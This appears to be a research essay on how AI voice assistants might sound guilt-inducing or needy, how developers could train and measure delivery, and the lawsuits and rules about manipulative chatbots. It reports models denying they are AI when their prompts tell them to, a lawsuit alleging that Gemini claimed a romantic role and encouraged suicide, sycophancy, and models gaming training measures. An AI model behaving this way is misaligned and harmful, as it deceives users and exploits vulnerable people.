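An average rating could hide the reactions that matter most. If nine listeners heard an ordinary farewell and one felt guilty about leaving, the average would look fine, although one user in ten might feel guilty too. A developer could instead set a limit on the share of listeners who report guilt. Because single ratings are so noisy, the developer would need to compare that share with the share for a deliberately ordinary farewell.

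### A rule that can be checked in words

Checking whether an assistant admits to being an AI is much simpler. Gausen and colleagues propose that it should do so whenever a user directly asks. They define the question with 20 versions, such as "Are you a human?", and sort the answers into three categories, of which only explicit disclosure passes. "I'm an AI" counts as explicit disclosure, "Nah, I don't really 'identify' as anything" is ambiguous, and "I'm Marcus—just a regular guy" is non-disclosure.

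The rule was clear enough for the researchers to test on a large scale. They combined the 20 questions with 35 system prompts and repeated each combination ten times, which gave 7,000 text tests per model. For voice, six synthetic speakers asked the questions, which raised the total to 42,000 per model. GPT-4o graded the answers without anyone having to judge how they sounded, and its grades agreed closely with people's on a sample.

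The models still often broke the rule. With an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, most disclosed that they were AI almost every time, although one from the voice company Hume did so much less often. When the prompt added a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most of the text models disclosed it in less than 50% of tests. When the prompt told them not to admit to being an AI, all six text models disclosed it in fewer than 1.5% of tests.

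GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text, while the results for Hume's model were mixed, so a developer can't assume that a rule will work equally well in both. Gausen and colleagues tested only single questions in English, and several of the models are now old. Newer ones may do better, but long conversations could make the rule harder to follow.

The rule is easy to check partly because it leaves out the hardest cases. Gausen and colleagues class "Are you my girlfriend?" as a question about a role, so an assistant may answer yes as long as it admits to being an AI when asked. This lets adults enjoy a romantic character without constant reminders that it is an AI, but the rule doesn't limit how loving or jealous the character sounds, and it doesn't help people who never think to ask whether they are talking to an AI.

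Gausen and colleagues added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the start of the prompts. Disclosure stayed below 25% when the rest of the prompt instructed the model to hide that it was an AI. They therefore recommend training the model to disclose, or using filters that catch evasive answers. A text filter can recognise "I'm just a regular guy", but a filter would need to analyse the audio to detect a hurt tone in a goodbye.

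## Can delivery be trained and measured as a safety target?

Models follow written instructions about tone only loosely, so a developer who wants to stop an assistant from sounding hurt when a user says goodbye would probably have to train the voice itself. Researchers already know how to train a speaking style. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 made voices more natural or better suited to the user's mood, and listeners noticed, but they didn't try to remove neediness or flirtation. Measuring these tones may be harder than training them, because automated judges often rate tone from the words rather than the sound.

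### Recordings of the right way to speak

The simplest way to train delivery is to have the model imitate recordings of good answers. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT's preset voices. A developer could hire an actor to record goodbyes for many conversations without sounding sorry that the user is leaving.

In *ParaS2S*, Yang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained Kimi-Audio, an open speech-to-speech model, to respond to the user's tone of voice. If someone said "The city is planning to build a new mall near my house" happily, the model was supposed to answer cheerfully. If they said it angrily, it was supposed to answer with sympathy. To make the training material, a language model wrote the replies and chose a style for each, a text-to-speech system spoke them, and people kept the recordings that were expressive enough. After training on up to 100 hours of this material, the model's score rose from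 2.35 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. An automated judge scored wording and style together, so the results don't show how much the delivery improved.

Imitation also teaches a model things that nobody intended. When Yang and colleagues trained on the recordings for more than ten passes, the model started giving short answers like the recorded ones, even to people who had asked for detail. A model trained on brisk, contented goodbyes might also become brisk with someone who is crying. Training only on good recordings also doesn't teach the model what is wrong with bad ones.

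### Preference training on two recordings of the same sentence

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. It makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Suppose an assistant has said "Okay, talk to you tomorrow" twice. In recording A it keeps an even pace, and in recording B it sighs and its voice sinks. Listeners prefer A. The calculation needs these symbols:

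- *x* is the conversation so far, and *t* is the text of the reply, which is the same in both recordings.
- *A* and *B* are the audio of the preferred and the rejected recording.
- *p* is the probability that the model in training gives to something, and *q* is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The bar in *p*(*t* | *x*) means "given".
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy.
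- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number *z* into a value between 0 and 1, and "log" is the natural logarithm.

Training tries to reduce a number called the loss. *NaturalFlow* (2026), which applies DPO to speech translation, gives it in an equivalent form, averaged over many pairs. For one pair it is:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( *p*(*t*, *A* | *x*) / *q*(*t*, *A* | *x*) ) − log( *p*(*t*, *B* | *x*) / *q*(*t*, *B* | *x*) ) ] )

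If the model writes its whole reply as text before it produces any audio, the probability of the reply splits into two factors:

*p*(*t*, *A* | *x*) = *p*(*t* | *x*) × *p*(*A* | *x*, *t*)

The same is true for *B* and for *q*. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the square bracket becomes:

[ *T* + log( *p*(*A* | *x*, *t*) / *q*(*A* | *x*, *t*) ) ] − [ *T* + log( *p*(*B* | *x*, *t*) / *q*(*B* | *x*, *t*) ) ]

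Here *T* = log( *p*(*t* | *x*) / *q*(*t* | *x*) ), the change in how likely the text is. Both recordings have the same text, so their *T* terms cancel. Only the audio terms remain, so the loss depends only on the delivery.

The table gives made-up log-probabilities for a model partway through training. They are large negative numbers because any particular recording is extremely unlikely.

| | Frozen copy | Model in training | Change |
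|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | −12.0 | −11.5 | +0.5 |
| Audio of A, even | −800 | −796 | +4 |
| Audio of B, hurt | −790 | −793 | −3 |

The change is 4.5 for A and −2.5 for B with the text included, and 4 and −3 without it, so the difference is 7 either way. If β is 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.7), or about 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the difference was zero. The loss would still be 0.40 if the text had become much more likely, with a change of +5 instead of +0.5.

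In this example, the trained model is still about 20 times as likely to produce the hurt recording as the even-toned one (e³), down from about 22,000 times (e¹⁰) before training. DPO rewards change relative to the frozen copy, so the loss can fall while the assistant still sounds hurt. To check, the developer has to generate new goodbyes and listen to them.

The cancellation also doesn't guarantee that the wording stays the same. The loss doesn't directly train the model to change its words, but the same network usually produces both words and sound, so adjusting it for one can change the other.

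### When text and audio alternate

Some models alternate between writing a few words and speaking them. The cancellation fails for these models because the later words depend on the earlier audio. Suppose the assistant has spoken "Okay, talk to you" and is about to write "tomorrow". The model can give "tomorrow" one probability in a recording where it follows an even voice and another where it follows a sigh.

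If training has made "tomorrow" more likely after the even voice (+0.8) and less likely after the sigh (−0.7), the text adds 1.5 to the difference between the recordings, raising the total from 7 to 8.5 even though the transcripts are identical. The aim was to stop the model sighing, but it has reduced its loss partly by learning which words should follow a sigh.

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a model that alternates between text and audio. When its developers applied DPO to both, the two sometimes stopped matching. They suspected that the training had damaged the model's ability to produce speech, so they removed the audio terms from the loss. This protected the voice, but people's preferences then directly trained only the words. A developer interested in delivery could remove the text terms instead, but would risk damaging the model's speech.

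### Which pairs to train on

The best evidence that preference pairs can improve delivery comes from Korean call-centre speech. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) report that rewarding a text-to-speech system for speech that software can transcribe correctly reduced its errors but made it monotonous, presumably because a flat voice is easy to transcribe. They then used DPO with a few hundred human-labelled pairs in each round of training. Listeners preferred the result to the monotonous voice and to strong commercial systems, and its error rate remained competitive.

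A few hundred pairs would not take much work to label. *FlexSpeech* (2025) used DPO to correct only the timing of synthetic speech, and its annotators compared about 60 pairs an hour. At that rate, one person could label 300 pairs in five hours. Tone would take longer, because listeners disagree about it so much that each pair would need more of them. If each pair needed 23 listeners, as the sarcasm ratings suggested, 300 pairs would take 115 person-hours, which a large company could easily afford.

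What people listen for matters more than the number of preference pairs. *JoyVoice* (2025) also applies DPO to audio, but it prefers whichever recordings software transcribes without error, so a seductive reading and a plain one would count as equally good. In *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), people did listen to the replies, but to find wording that suits speech. *Breaking the Quality--Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) studied a different task, isolating one person's voice from a mixture. It ranked the same outputs by several criteria and found that the choice of criterion determined whether DPO worked or the model gamed the measure.

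Raters asked "Which sounds more natural?" could easily choose the hurt goodbye over the even one, since people do sound disappointed when a friend leaves early. If asked "Which would make it easier for you to go?", they would probably choose the even one. The same pair could therefore train a model towards neediness or away from it, depending on the question.

### Reinforcement learning with an audio judge

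People can't rate every reply during a long training run, so researchers train an audio judge, a model that rates speech from the audio. In reinforcement learning, the speech model produces several replies, the judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

Yang and colleagues added reinforcement learning as a second stage after training on the recordings, and Kimi-Audio's average score rose further, from 3.96 to 4.38. Twenty hours of recordings followed by reinforcement learning gave a better result than 100 hours of recordings alone. With only five hours of recordings, the second stage didn't help, because the model produced too few good replies to learn from.

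Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (2026), in *GSRM*, did something similar at Meta. People rated thousands of synthetic conversations on expressiveness, intonation, pacing and other qualities, and on how human each sounded overall. The judge learned to describe the pitch, loudness and length of individual vowels before giving its own ratings. Shen and colleagues then used the judge to train one of Meta's speech models on 9,200 spoken prompts. In blind-style comparisons with the version that lacked this training, listeners preferred the new model's naturalness in 82% of cases and its tone in 74%. The judge had also scored wording, so listeners may have preferred the new model's tone partly because of what it said.

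These results suggest that an audio judge can change a model's delivery considerably. But Shen and colleagues' overall target was human-likeness, and a voice that sounds wounded when someone leaves can meet that target. Yang and colleagues aimed for replies that fit the user's state. This is closer to a safety target, but a flirtatious reply to a flirtatious user might also meet it.

Reinforcement learning can also correct only behaviour that occurs during training. Shen and colleagues trained on single replies. If an assistant sounds needy only after an hour with a lonely user, the neediness would never appear in this kind of training, so even an excellent judge could not penalise it.

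### Steering a voice while it speaks

A developer can also change the tone of a finished model without retraining it. At each layer of the network, the speech so far corresponds to a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers play the model sad recordings and neutral ones, average the activations for each, and subtract:

sad direction = average activations for sad speech − average activations for neutral speech

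Adding a multiple of this direction while the model speaks should make it sound sadder, and subtracting it should do the opposite. *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models* (2026) describes how to blend emotions by adding several directions in chosen proportions. *EmoSteer-TTS* (2025) refines the method by using only the moments of a recording that an emotion classifier rates most relevant, and *EmoShift* (2026) does so by learning its directions through training. *Activation Steering for Accent-Neutralized Zero-Shot Text-To-Speech* (2026), the nearest parallel to removing neediness, reduces an accent while preserving the speaker's timbre.

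*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) tested steering on delivery alone. Kuli forced Moshi, an open model that can listen and speak at the same time, to say 720 emotionally neutral sentences, and changed only the direction added to its activations. Kuli then used an emotion classifier to score each recording from 0 to 1 and a speech recogniser to count the wrong words.

| Direction added | Score for that emotion | Score for happiness | Word errors |
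|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.16 | 24% |
| Sad | 0.65 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Happy | 0.48 | 0.48 | 62% |
| Angry | 0.18 | 0.33 | 32% |
| Surprised | 0.14 | 0.46 | 72% |

Only sadness worked very well, and the voice scored as sadder than real sad recordings, which scored 0.45. When Kuli tried to make the voice angry or surprised, it mostly sounded happy. Speech also became much harder to understand. Random directions of the same size produced word error rates between 21% and 29%, so the emotional directions themselves caused most of the damage. Kuli used a compressed version of Moshi, which made more errors to begin with.

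Moshi's activations did distinguish between angry, happy and surprised speech. A simple classifier reading them identified the emotion correctly 68% of the time, against 33% by chance. But the directions for the three emotions had a lot in common, probably because all three emotions are energetic. Removing half of the common part raised the score for anger from 0.18 to 0.29, but removing all of it lowered the score to 0.02. For surprise, removing even half lowered the score.

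Neediness could be at least as hard to separate from warmth. A developer who subtracted neediness might also remove the softness that comforts a bereaved user. Kuli tested neither, but the result for anger is a good reason to check what else changes when a direction is added or subtracted.

### The preset-voice classifier as a precedent

Developers can check the model's output instead of changing the model. The classifier that cut GPT-4o off when it strayed from its preset voice shows that a company can monitor a property of sound in a live product.

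OpenAI reported that in English the classifier caught all real deviations (a recall of 1.0) and that 96% of its alarms were correct (a precision of 0.96). In other languages, recall was also 1.0 and precision was 0.95, but OpenAI acknowledged that it was ending more conversations in those languages than necessary.

Precision depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a classifier for needy tone achieved the same figures on a test set where half the recordings were needy, catching every needy one and wrongly flagging about 4% of the others. If only one reply in 1,000 sounded needy in real use, the classifier would raise about 42 false alarms for every correct one. Users wouldn't tolerate being cut off each time, so the developer would need a gentler response, such as repeating the sentence in a plainer tone.

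Recognising a speaker is also much easier than recognising exploitation. The developer has recordings of the approved voice to compare with, and the right answer stays the same throughout the conversation. OpenAI could make test cases with known answers by using its other preset voices and samples of human speech. There is no reference recording for exploitation. A sigh may be needy after "I'm off to bed" and sympathetic after "I lost my job", so a classifier would need the conversation as well as the audio. Listeners would disagree about many of the training examples, and the harm might appear only weeks later.

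### How well audio judges agree with people

An audio judge would have to do better than a speaker classifier, because it has to interpret what it hears. Chiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two AI judges with human raters in *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles*, with encouraging results. The judges and raters scored recordings of four speech models that tried to follow instructions such as whispering, sobbing or stressing a word, and then acted out dialogues. The better judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with individual raters slightly more than the raters agreed with one another.

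That comparison favors the judge because Chiang and colleagues averaged five of its answers, which removes some of its inconsistency, but compared that average with single listeners. Shen and colleagues had the same problem when they treated the agreement between two halves of a panel as the upper limit for their judge. A perfect judge of listeners' average opinion would agree with a noisy panel more than two noisy half-panels agree with each other. The last column of the table shows an estimate of how high such a judge could score, assuming that the listeners' errors are independent. All figures are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

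| What they rated | People with people | Best audio judge with people | Best possible judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions about style (Chiang and colleagues) | 0.60 | 0.64 | about 0.77 |
| Style in acted dialogues (Chiang and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.32 | about 0.50 |
| Human-likeness in new recordings (Shen and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.47 | about 0.83 |

The judges come fairly close to the limit when an instruction specifies exactly what to listen for, but they fall much further short on human-likeness, which is vaguer. Shen and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a few rated examples and no further training, and it reached only 0.14 on the same new recordings.

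An automated judge can agree closely with people's ratings without using the reply's tone. Yang and colleagues built a judge in which separate models describe the speech and a language model then rates the reply. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with people's when it had accurate information about the user and a description of the reply's tone. The correlation was still 0.76 when they withheld everything about how the reply sounded, so nearly all the agreement came from the words and the user's state.

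The judge did slightly worse when given a label for the reply's emotion than when given no information about the sound. Yang and colleagues suggest that tones such as "reassuring" or "apologetic" don't correspond to emotions such as anger or joy. Neediness probably doesn't either, so an off-the-shelf emotion detector would be a poor substitute for a judge trained on the tone itself.

Jeon, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *ParaPairAudioBench*, tested whether AI judges rely on words. They assembled 5,175 pairs of recordings and asked which recording in each pair better matched a given style, speed, emphasis, age or gender, with a tie allowed in most cases. People were right 79.2% of the time, and the best AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right 61.5% of the time. On style, Gemini scored 83.8% when both speakers said the same words, almost as well as people. When the words differed, it scored 36.6%,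 close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, while people still scored 85.3%.

This is encouraging for a test that keeps the wording fixed, as the two goodbyes do. But judges also struggled with emphasis on a single word. With the same wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 43.5% and people scored 87.3%. Judges may therefore miss the disappointment in a goodbye when only a drop in the voice on "tomorrow" conveys it.

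The judges also rarely recognised when two recordings were equally good or bad. On style, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised only 18% of ties and GPT-4o 4%, while people recognised 85%. Given two harmless goodbyes, such a judge would usually rate one as needier, and training would then push the model away from a good way of speaking. These models are now fairly old and newer ones may do better, but developers should measure how well any judge recognises ties before using it as a reward.

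An assistant trained against a judge that relies on words could learn to say "Great, sleep well!" in a crestfallen voice, because the cheerful words would still score well. Yang and colleagues reduced this reliance on words by training parts of their judge on identical sentences spoken in different styles, so that the words gave no clue to the answer. This improved the judge's agreement with people most for sarcasm and emotion.

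### What a fit test would need

A good test would start with a fixed set of replies, each spoken in plain, warm, disappointed and flirtatious tones. Several speakers should record each version, or the judge might learn that one speaker sounds needy. Listeners and judges would hear the recordings in pairs, in both orders, because some judges favour whichever comes first or second. Jeon and colleagues found a gap of up to 29 percentage points between the two positions.

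The developer would then have to repeat the test in each language and culture, as it would with the rubric. Chiang and colleagues tested only English, and Shin and colleagues only Korean.

The conversations would also need to be much longer than those researchers have used. Chiang and colleagues' dialogues lasted a minute, and Shen and colleagues' recordings averaged under 50 seconds. Someone who has talked to an assistant every night for a month may hear a sigh differently from a rater hearing the assistant for the first time. A developer could at least play raters the ten minutes before the farewell, and could ask regular users to rate their own conversations.

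Finally, the test has to predict what happens to users. A company could randomly assign people to one of two deliveries for several weeks, with the same instructions about content, and record whether they stopped when they had meant to, whether they felt guilty about leaving, and how dependent they became. If replies that a judge rates as needy don't worsen these outcomes, the company would be training its voice only to satisfy the judge. Shen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues measured speech quality, which doesn't show how delivery affects users.

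### Would raters reward harmful warmth?

Raters may like affectionate machines less than people assume when they worry that preference training will favor the voice that flatters users. Kirk and colleagues' idea of social reward hacking depends on a similar assumption.

*COMPANIONSIM* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used a language model to simulate 2,240 text conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them the chatbot displayed one of 13 companionship behaviours, such as validating the user's feelings, describing its own emotions or claiming a romantic relationship. Among 628 Americans who read the conversations, these behaviours slightly lowered how much people liked the chatbot (−0.08) and how far they would rely on it for information (−0.13). A second study of 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria found smaller reductions in both. The behaviours also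 made the chatbot seem less human-like and reduced people's emotional trust in it.

Claims of a relationship with the user, such as "Well, my darling", lowered all four ratings in both studies. The chatbot sometimes made these claims while answering ordinary factual questions, so readers may have objected for the same reason people objected to the outfit remark in OpenAI's algebra demonstration. In the American study, women and older people reacted more negatively than men and younger people.

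This is evidence that raters don't always reward affection, but it may not apply to the person receiving it. The participants were reading someone else's conversation, and a pet name that embarrasses an onlooker can please the person it's meant for. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The effects were also small, and the comparison conversations contained some companionship too. An automated check found validation in 57% of the conversations where nobody had asked for it. Since participants only read the words, the study can't show how they would have reacted to a tender voice.

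In the American study, people also liked the chatbot less, and relied on it less, when it mentioned that it was an AI. This is a worry for preference training, because a developer who trained on these ratings would discourage the harmless "I am an AI" along with the problematic "my darling".

Asking people who are talking to the assistant would capture what onlookers miss, but its warmth could influence them. A developer could ask them separately which voice they preferred and whether they had felt free to leave, then not reward any voice that did badly on the second question.

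### A cold voice and a less accurate one

Penalising a model for sounding needy can make its voice flat, because a flat voice easily avoids the penalty. The call-centre voice became monotonous without anyone intending it, because the reward measured errors but not expression. The neutral voice in the ChatGPT trial more often missed chances to offer support, which suggests that a flat voice would fail users who need it.

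Preference pairs can keep a voice model from becoming cold if the developer chooses the preferred recordings carefully. If the preferred goodbye is always flat and the rejected one always sounds hurt, the model may learn that emotion is bad. Making the preferred goodbye warm and contented forces the model to learn the difference between affection and reproach. The developer should also include replies to people in distress, preferring a gentle delivery to an indifferent one, and count coldness as a failure in the final test.

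Training a model for warmth might also make it try so hard to please people that it stops correcting them. Anthis and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency to put agreement with users ahead of accuracy, as routine in AI companions and mental health chatbots, and cite Malmqvist's work on it. This doesn't show that warmth causes sycophancy, because companies may have trained those chatbots to agree with people as well as to sound kind.

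Yang and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. Their model learned to answer sad or angry users more sympathetically and largely kept its scores on VoiceBench, a general test of spoken assistants. They had limited how much training could change the model, which probably helped. But a model could pass a test of general ability and still agree with a frightened user who says that a lump can't be serious because it doesn't hurt.

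Training a model on two spoken readings of the same sentence should be less likely to make it agree with wrong answers than training it on warmer replies, because the words are identical and the loss doesn't directly reward agreement. But the same network produces both the words and the sound, so a developer would still have to check. They could ask the model the same factual questions before and after training, including some where an upset speaker has already given a wrong answer, and count how often the model agrees with that answer.

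## What have courts and lawmakers done about emotionally manipulative voices?

Developers who train an assistant not to sound hurt or flirtatious mostly do so by choice. No court appears to have held a company liable for the way its AI speaks. California and New York laws on companion chatbots mainly require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine and to respond properly if a user is suicidal. The European Union's ban on manipulative AI could cover a tone of voice, but only if it causes significant harm or is likely to. China has gone further, with rules specifically for AI that interacts with people emotionally.

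### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. His son Jonathan, who was 36, had died by suicide the previous October after about two months of conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot. No court has yet tested the family's allegations.

Jonathan Gavalas first used Gemini for ordinary things such as video games, shopping and travel. According to the complaint, as quoted by the Miami Herald, he started using the spoken version, Gemini Live, on 12 August 2025 and told it that night, "you're way too real". Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports the family's claim that Gemini's tone then changed. It allegedly adopted a persona he hadn't requested, called him its "husband" and "king", and spoke as if it could influence real-world events.

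*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a man talked to Gemini's voice as his "AI wife" and came to believe that it was conscious. The suit also alleges that Gemini sent him on missions to obtain a robot body for it and, when these failed, encouraged him to end his life.

The transcripts seem more mixed than this summary suggests. *Gemini Said They Could Only Be Together if He Killed Himself* (Jargon, 2026) reports that Gemini reminded him several times that it was a language model engaged in role-play, but the story then resumed. At times it tried to end the conversation. On the last day, it directed him to a suicide hotline a couple of times, although it had urged him on earlier that day.

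It is also unclear who created the persona. Jargon writes that Gavalas named the chatbot Xia, while AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* reports that the complaint alleges the chatbot began calling itself that. If he chose the name, Google could more easily argue that he had started a fiction and Gemini had played along, though a user who starts a fiction can later stop recognising it as one.

Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* offers sympathy to the family and says Gemini told him it was AI and referred him to a crisis hotline "many times". It adds that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". Enterprise AI World's *Google Gemini Faces First Wrongful Death Lawsuit* reports that Google described the conversations as part of a long fantasy role-play. The reminders count in Google's favour, but they may have had little effect if the same affectionate voice returned a minute later.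 AI Law Wiki lists an allegation that his account triggered 38 flags for sensitive content and that nobody intervened.

The family is suing for negligence, defective design and unfair competition, and wants damages and a court order changing Gemini's design. In May 2026 Google asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that the family's claims are nominally about design but really about what the chatbot said, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026). Google added that courts have consistently rejected such product liability claims, partly to avoid difficult questions about free speech. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google also argued the father has no basis for his unfair competition claim. No ruling on the motion appears to have been reported.

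### What would tie the harm to the voice?

The family could win without separating the voice's effect from that of Gemini's other features. Under California law, a defect generally has to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause, so a jury could consider the voice, the words, the memory and the persona together. But if the judge ruled that the First Amendment protects Gemini's words, the family would have a strong reason to base its case on features such as the voice.

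The timing alone is weak evidence about the voice, because several things changed at about the same time. Google released another Gemini feature the day after Gavalas first used Gemini Live, according to the Miami Herald. He also upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose "affective dialog" feature responds to emotion in the user's voice, and he was going through a divorce. The shift in "tone" that the family describes includes pet names and claims about the world, which are part of the wording rather than the sound of the voice.

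To show that Gemini's delivery contributed, the family would first need to know how it sounded. Joel Gavalas found chat logs running to 2,000 printed pages, but a transcript can't show whether a voice was tender or flat. If recordings exist, independent listeners could rate them against a plain reading of the same words. Without recordings, experts could try to recreate the conversations, although a speech-to-speech model may say the same sentence differently each time.

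Experts could also send Gavalas's early messages to the same version of Gemini many times, in writing and aloud, with its memory of past conversations on and off. If the romantic persona appeared just as often in writing, the voice probably didn't create it. The voice could still have made the persona more convincing to him. His remark that Gemini was "way too real" supports this, but he made it on the first night and also called the experience "creepy", so the remark doesn't show that the voice attracted him.

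Speaking aloud may have contributed regardless of the voice's tone. Jargon reports that, according to Google, people have longer conversations with Gemini when they speak to it, and the complaint alleges that Google engineered Gemini Live to have this effect. Longer conversations give a delusion more time to develop, and a model's safeguards may work less well in them. A flat voice might also have kept him talking, as the formal one did with people in the four-week ChatGPT trial.

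Other cases show that people can form dangerous beliefs about a chatbot without an expressive voice. The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* describes a cognitively impaired man who had a seemingly romantic exchange with a Meta chatbot on Facebook Messenger. The chatbot assured him it was real and gave him an address, and he died after a fall on his way there. Google could use such cases to argue that Gemini's words would have been enough without its voice, but they don't rule out that the voice had an additional effect. German and Danish researchers cited by Jargon suggest that speech may further blur the distinction between people and chatbots, though this is a theory and not a finding about Gavalas.

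The family would also have to show that a safer design would probably have made a difference. That design could have a calmer voice, refuse to play a spouse, or end the conversation when someone is in danger. If refusing the role or ending the conversation would have saved him whatever the voice sounded like, the family has less need to prove anything about tone.

### Is a tone of voice design or speech?

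The closest precedent is a case that Megan Garcia brought in Florida in October 2024 against Google and Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to artificial characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after becoming attached to one of the chatbots. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that she concluded the app can be a product under product liability law. She limited this to claims about defects in the app, not ideas or expressions within it.

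Conway also declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. She wrote that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (quoted by Futurism). They could have argued the point again later, but JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the case. Her ruling doesn't bind the California judge in Gavalas.

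Tone is hard to place on either side of Conway's distinction. A company casts a voice, trains it and decides whether it should respond to emotion before any user speaks. These decisions look like product design, similar to a carmaker's choice of warning sound. But a model generates each sigh along with the sentence, and the sigh can convey regret as clearly as the words "I'm sorry you're going". In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the US Supreme Court recognised that people choose words for their emotional force as well as their literal meaning, and protected both. A company could argue that tone deserves the same protection.

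A claim about how the company built the voice would therefore probably be safer than a claim about one sad goodbye. If internal documents showed that a company kept a disappointed tone because it made calls longer, a court could consider that decision without judging what the voice expressed in any particular call.

AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, a commentary from a conservative American think tank, argues that the First Amendment protects what chatbots say. If so, most negligence claims would fail unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for inciting violence. The commentary also points out that many factors influence a suicide, which makes causation a separate problem in each case.

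### Other lawsuits and inquiries

Most of the other litigation concerns what chatbots said. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that by July 2026 OpenAI faced about two dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had led people to harm themselves or others, and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The National Law Review describes allegations that OpenAI released ChatGPT without enough testing of its "sycophantic design". A ruling that agreeableness can be a design defect would help anyone making the same argument about an affectionate voice.

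One lawsuit over the voices in Gemini Live concerns how they were made rather than whether they are manipulative. Loevy & Loevy's *Complaint* (2026), filed for seven broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators, accuses Google of using real people's voices to build its voice AI, an objection similar to Johansson's about Sky. If the plaintiffs won, Google might have to pay them or change how it trains its models, but a voice made entirely with consenting actors could be just as manipulative.

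American officials have looked at companion chatbots more broadly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they assess their chatbots' effects on children. In Senate testimony the same month, Garcia (2025) accused Character.AI and Google of designing chatbots to "love bomb" users and keep children online for as long as possible. Her accusation doesn't distinguish between voice and text, but it would apply equally to both.

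The question about delivery arises more directly with talking toys, because young children can't read a chatbot's replies. The consumer group U.S. PIRG tested several AI toys for its November 2025 report, *Trouble in Toyland*, and found that some acted dismayed when the tester said they had to leave. This is very close to the hurt goodbye, but young children are much less likely than adults to recognise it as a performance. PIRG is a campaign group, however, and its test was not an official finding that any toy had broken the law.

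In the United States, courts may set the first limits. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) notes that new legislation has opponents across the political spectrum, some of whom fear that age checks could lead to censorship. But lawsuits usually begin after someone has suffered serious harm, and a settlement can leave the legal question unanswered, as it did in Garcia's case.

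### What the new rules require

The four main sets of rules differ in which products they cover and whether anyone has to prove harm. For China, the table lists provisions from the draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026, and their wording may differ.

| Rules | Products covered | What companies must or mustn't do | Proof of harm or intent | Enforcement |
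|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Any AI system | Not use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation | Distorted behaviour, with significant harm caused or reasonably likely; an intention to harm isn't necessary | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 243 | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose AI where people might be misled; have a suicide protocol; remind known minors to take breaks | Someone who sues must show an injury caused by a violation | Private lawsuits, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
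| New York's companion law | Systems that simulate a relationship using memory, unprompted emotional questions and personal dialogue | Have a suicide protocol; tell users regularly that they aren't talking to a human | Neither | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| China's rules (draft) | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally, including by audio | Not manipulate users' emotions or aim to make them addicted; let users leave easily | Some bans depend on the provider's aims, others on the conduct | Regulators, who can order corrections or suspend a service |

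If a general assistant says "Okay, talk to you tomorrow" in a hurt tone whenever the user ends a call, a rule against this would have to address the tone or the company's reasons for using it.

### Europe: a broad ban with a high threshold

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI has applied since February 2025 and is not limited to words. It covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", and the Act's preamble mentions audio as one way to influence people without their noticing. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also discuss companion apps that imitate human speech and emotion and make users dependent. A hurt tone of voice could therefore count as a manipulative technique.

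The required effect is harder to prove. A regulator would have to show that the tone appreciably impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, that this led to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that the decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Feeling guilty and talking for another minute is hardly significant harm. But the guidelines recognise psychological harm and allow for effects that accumulate, so it might count if a user loses sleep every night for months because they can't bring themselves to hang up.

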